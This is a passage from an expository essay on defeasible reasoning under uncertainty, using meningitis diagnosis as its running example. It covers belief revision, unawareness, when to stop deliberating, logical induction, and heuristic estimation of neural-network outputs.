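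Båve prefers to count instances of a rule. A deductive rule has too many for a proportion to make sense, so he suggests counting within a large finite set, such as all the instances that a fixed vocabulary can express in sentences up to a certain length. Different sets should give similar answers, because sentence length doesn't affect whether modus ponens preserves truth. But the choice of set matters a great deal for a doctor's default. "Mostly granulocytes, so bacterial meningitis" was right less often among the Dutch patients with lower white-cell counts than in the study as a whole. We can therefore call a default reliable only for a stated population, which brings back the reference class problem.

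Probability bounds avoid any appeal to intuition. Adams's theorem gives exact limits on how much doubt System P can pass from its defaults to a conclusion. But the bounds support too little, since they give no minimum probability that a green bird flies. They also cannot be reduced to a single strength for each conclusion, calculated from the strengths of its parts. Hosni and Landes give a short proof, which a fair coin can illustrate. If a formula could calculate the probability that two claims are both true from their separate probabilities, it would have to give "heads and heads" the same probability as "heads and tails", because heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2. But the actual probabilities are 1/2 and 0. Pollock's weakest-link principle is a formula of this kind, so it cannot be right in general if strength means probability.

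The remaining candidate is utility, which judges a logic by how well people do when they act on its conclusions. This is closest to the purpose of a practical logic. But Thorn and Schurz found in simulations that changing the scoring rule could reverse the judgment of a system, and any real scoring rule depends on the stakes. A hospital could compare two sets of rules by what happened to its patients, but this would show only which set was better for that hospital. If Norton is right that facts about the subject make an inductive inference good, there may be no more general standard.

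### Where defaults come from

People who use these logics have to supply the defaults. They get these defaults by induction and abduction, whose formal study the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "quite rudimentary". Probability theory helps, but it does not turn a set of records into a short list of rules with exceptions. A solution would produce such a list and give some assurance about how often conclusions drawn from it will be wrong.

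Suppose a hospital records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient. A rule's condition may require a fact to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible conditions. Each patient meets about a million of them. The 541 episodes that Staal and colleagues examined could together meet at most 570 million, so more than four fifths of the conditions would have no cases.

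Conditions with a few cases are more dangerous, because they seem to have evidence behind them. About 22% of the 541 episodes were bacterial meningitis. If a condition unrelated to the disease fits five episodes, there is about a 30% chance that none of them was meningitis. Among 1,000 such conditions, about 300 would look like perfect rules for excluding the disease. Doctors avoid most of these by asking which facts could plausibly matter, but that requires judgement about causes and explanations, for which there is no formal theory.

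The AGM theory of belief revision does not explain how people come to accept a default, because it covers only beliefs in plain statements, and "if A, then normally B" is not one. A natural way to add such conditionals is the Ramsey test, by which you accept the conditional exactly when you would believe B after learning A. Gärdenfors proved that adding conditionals this way makes the theory trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests avoiding this result by giving up Preservation, which the example of the two friends and the Ford already gave us reason to do.

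AGM also does not determine how the order of importance among beliefs should change after a revision. People give up the beliefs that matter least to them when new information contradicts old beliefs, but without an updated order, the theory offers no guidance on a second revision. Researchers have not agreed on a remedy.

Matías Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors have looked for a psychological origin of defaults. They start from conceptual spaces, in which similar things lie close together, and derive the order of defaults from the shape of the space. On this approach, we expect a bird to fly because typical birds do, and penguins lie far from typical birds. This may well describe how people form expectations, but it is less useful for correcting them. A doctor whose idea of a typical case comes from adults may have the wrong expectations about infants.

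### Possibilities nobody listed

A doctor who thinks cerebral malaria unlikely gives it a low probability, which evidence can raise. If the doctor has not thought of malaria, there is no probability for Bayes's rule to raise. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness. Unawareness also affects decisions, because the usual theory starts from a complete list of acts and possible situations.

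In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when a new possibility comes to mind, we should lower the probabilities of the old ones without changing the ratios between them. Suppose a doctor gives bacterial meningitis a probability of 60%, viral meningitis 30% and influenza 10%. A colleague then suggests that a drug may have caused the inflammation, and the doctor gives this 20%. The other three fall to 48%, 24% and 8%.

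The rule fails when the new possibility changes the meaning of the evidence. If the doctor had favoured bacterial meningitis because a culture grew bacteria, and the colleague suggests that the bottles were contaminated, the ratio between the probabilities of the two kinds of meningitis should change too. The rule also does not determine the 20%, and it applies only after somebody has thought of the new possibility.

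Anyone who has to act before then needs an allowance for the unknown, and sometimes a rough one is enough. With *B* at 30 and *C* at 1, treating a patient who has a 31% chance of meningitis gains about 8.5 points on average. Suppose the doctor sets aside a 5% chance for illnesses nobody has thought of. Treatment would be a mistake only if the antibiotics did more than about 160 points of harm in those cases, over five times the harm of missing a case of meningitis. A hospital could estimate the 5% by recording how often the final diagnosis was missing from the doctor's first list, although this would overlook patients whose illness nobody ever identified. Without a history of similar cases, any such figure is a guess.

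Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that no procedure can certify that a list is good enough. Fauriat, who states that a language model wrote the paper's prose, uses "frame" for the variables, categories and models that someone chooses before calculating. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What lies outside the frame does not widen the error bars. It does not appear at all.
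2. So no calculation within the frame can show that the frame is adequate.
3. A procedure for judging frames has to specify what to check and what counts as adequate.
4. This specification is finite and may omit something, so the procedure is itself a frame.
5. Judging that frame would take another procedure, and so on without end.

Fauriat compares the regress to Hume's problem and the no-free-lunch theorems, but the regress is an informal argument, not a theorem. In one example, an engineer designs a structure to carry 1.5 times the expected load. According to Fauriat, this guards only against the kinds of failure on the engineer's list. That seems slightly too strong, since extra strength also helps against some causes nobody considered.

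The regress is a good reason not to expect a certificate, but people can sometimes discover from within a frame that something is missing. Astronomers knew their calculations left something out before they knew what it was, because Uranus was not where any of them had predicted. The turkey that Fauriat borrows from Bertrand Russell had no such warning, since the farmer fed it every morning until the day he killed it.

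Fauriat does not claim that all frames are equally good. Instead of a procedure, Fauriat recommends habits such as imagining that a plan has failed and asking why, or inviting a hostile review. Nobody could prove that these habits find everything, but a hospital could measure whether doctors who use them leave fewer diagnoses off their lists.

### When to stop looking for defeaters

Such habits take time, and a patient with suspected meningitis should have antibiotics within the hour. But stopping early is awkward because each new argument can change the status of a conclusion. In the cell counter example, the technician's warning turned out to concern another machine. A doctor who stopped after the warning would have considered more arguments than one who stopped before it, but would have ended up further from the final answer.

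Someone who finds a deductive proof can stop, because no additional premise will invalidate it. A deductive conclusion that follows from infinitely many premises also follows from finitely many of them, a property called compactness. Defeasible logics generally lack compactness, so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, we may be unsure whether a conclusion follows even when we have a convincing argument for it.

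One approach, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed for computers in 1991, treats further thought as an act whose expected benefit is weighed against the harm from delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the patient's records contain a reason not to give the drug. Each minute of reading has a 20% chance of finding the reason if it is there, and finding it is worth 30. The first minute is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.6. If a minute's delay does 0.1 of harm on the same scale, the doctor should start reading.

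Each minute of reading that turns up nothing makes it less likely that there is anything to find. After eight minutes the probability is 1.8%, and the expected benefit of a ninth minute is 0.11. After nine minutes the probability is 1.5%, and the expected benefit of a tenth is 0.09, which is less than the harm from another minute's delay, so the doctor should stop. If the harm from each minute's delay were 1, the doctor should not read the records at all.

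The calculation also shows how strong the evidence from an unsuccessful search is. Robert Moore, a computer scientist, pointed out that people infer they have no sister because they would know about her if they had one. The strength of this inference depends on how likely they would be to know. In default logic, by contrast, "no reason against the drug" passes the same consistency check after one minute of reading as after nine.

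But the doctor seldom knows these figures, because they concern reasons that nobody has found yet. Deciding whether to search also takes time, and so does deciding whether that decision is worth the time. People cut this regress short with rules they fix in advance, such as a checklist of questions about allergies. A solution would be such a rule and a limit on how much worse it does than stopping at the best possible point. Schurz's method of weighting predictions by their track record looks promising because its guarantee applies after any number of rounds. However, it requires knowing afterwards how every method would have done, and a doctor who stopped reading after two minutes usually never learns what a third minute would have revealed.

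### Uncertainty about what follows

A computer can also run out of time while working out the consequences of the information it already has. Suppose a hospital asks whether its 300 dosing rules can ever contradict one another. The question has a definite answer, but the computer may not find it before the hospital needs it. The usual theory of probability leaves no room for doubt about the answer, just as it leaves none about the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved.

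In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for probabilities of this kind. They treat them as prices in a market:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true.
2. Meanwhile, a separate program keeps proving theorems, so that every provable statement eventually has a proof.
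3. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is any program that can work out its trades efficiently, which means that the time it needs does not grow too fast from day to day.
4. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. What is possible on a given day depends on what the proofs so far have ruled out.
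5. The reasoner meets the criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose every statement in some easily generated series is provable, but the reasoner keeps pricing shares in new ones at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy another. The trader gains 40 cents each time and never risks more than 60 cents. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must therefore raise its prices for new statements in the series towards $1, even if their proofs will take far longer to arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion, but theirs is much too slow for practical use.

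The criterion concerns only the long run. A trader who wins a million dollars and then stops winning has not exploited the reasoner. So if we took a reasoner that meets the criterion and replaced its prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still meet the criterion. Reichenbach's defence of the straight rule had the same weakness. A hospital that needs to know by Friday whether its rules conflict has no assurance that Friday's price will be close to right.

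Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, add that systems of this kind could learn to trust good informal arguments only after such arguments had predicted well. Christiano and colleagues wanted a theory of the arguments themselves, starting from a principle mathematicians already use. If we know nothing about how two events are related, we presume they are independent and multiply their probabilities. The doctor did much the same by treating the white-cell count and the symptoms as separate pieces of evidence for meningitis.

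Their main example is the twin prime conjecture, which was unproved when they wrote. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs. A number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If *x* and *x* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *N*)², which near 10,000 is about 1 in 85. Adding up these probabilities over all *x* gives an infinite expected number of pairs. But if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

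The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Until someone notices this, the argument gives the false prediction a probability of 1. That probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the argument has overlooked a connection between the numbers.

Christiano and colleagues would like a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes any set of arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess. It should have these properties:

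- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- A proof that a quantity is at least zero can keep its estimate from falling below zero, whatever other arguments the program receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

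In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. One of their examples is a small circuit whose output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each of these values is 1 for 3/8 of the possible inputs, so presuming independence gives a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%, that the output is 1. The true figure is 25%, because both values depend on a shared input. An estimator can keep track of such connections, but the best one they could devise often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

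Each new argument need not improve an ideal estimator's estimate, because even good arguments sometimes make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing else, so we estimate their sum at 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has doubled our error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore usually mislead even an ideal estimator.

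*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still found little other work on formalising such arguments. In 2025 the researchers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center turned to a narrower goal, which the Center's *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling allows. A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by fixed weights and applies a simple function. The usual way to estimate the network's average output is to run it on many random inputs.

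Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network.) Their program approximates how the numbers in each layer are distributed, including their averages and how they vary together, and uses this to do the same for the next layer. They proved that for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, this can reach a given high accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, the number of values in each layer. The proof covers only some of the functions that a layer can apply.

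In tests on networks with 256 values per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (those between input and output) and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events, which matter in decisions where the worst outcome is also the least likely. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,700, an estimate from 5,700 samples is worse than guessing that the probability is zero. With a similar amount of computation, the new method's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

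Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* traces its general method to the 2022 paper and credits the narrower goal with the details that made the method accurate. The centre has also launched a public contest to improve the algorithms. But the 2022 estimator was supposed to weigh arguments that other people gave it, and this program does not. Its guarantee also does not cover narrow, very deep or trained networks. Training a network to do a task creates dependencies among its weights that a presumption of independence would miss.

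Wu and colleagues conjecture that reasoning can match any estimation method if it also accounts for how the weights were chosen. If they are right, we could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play.
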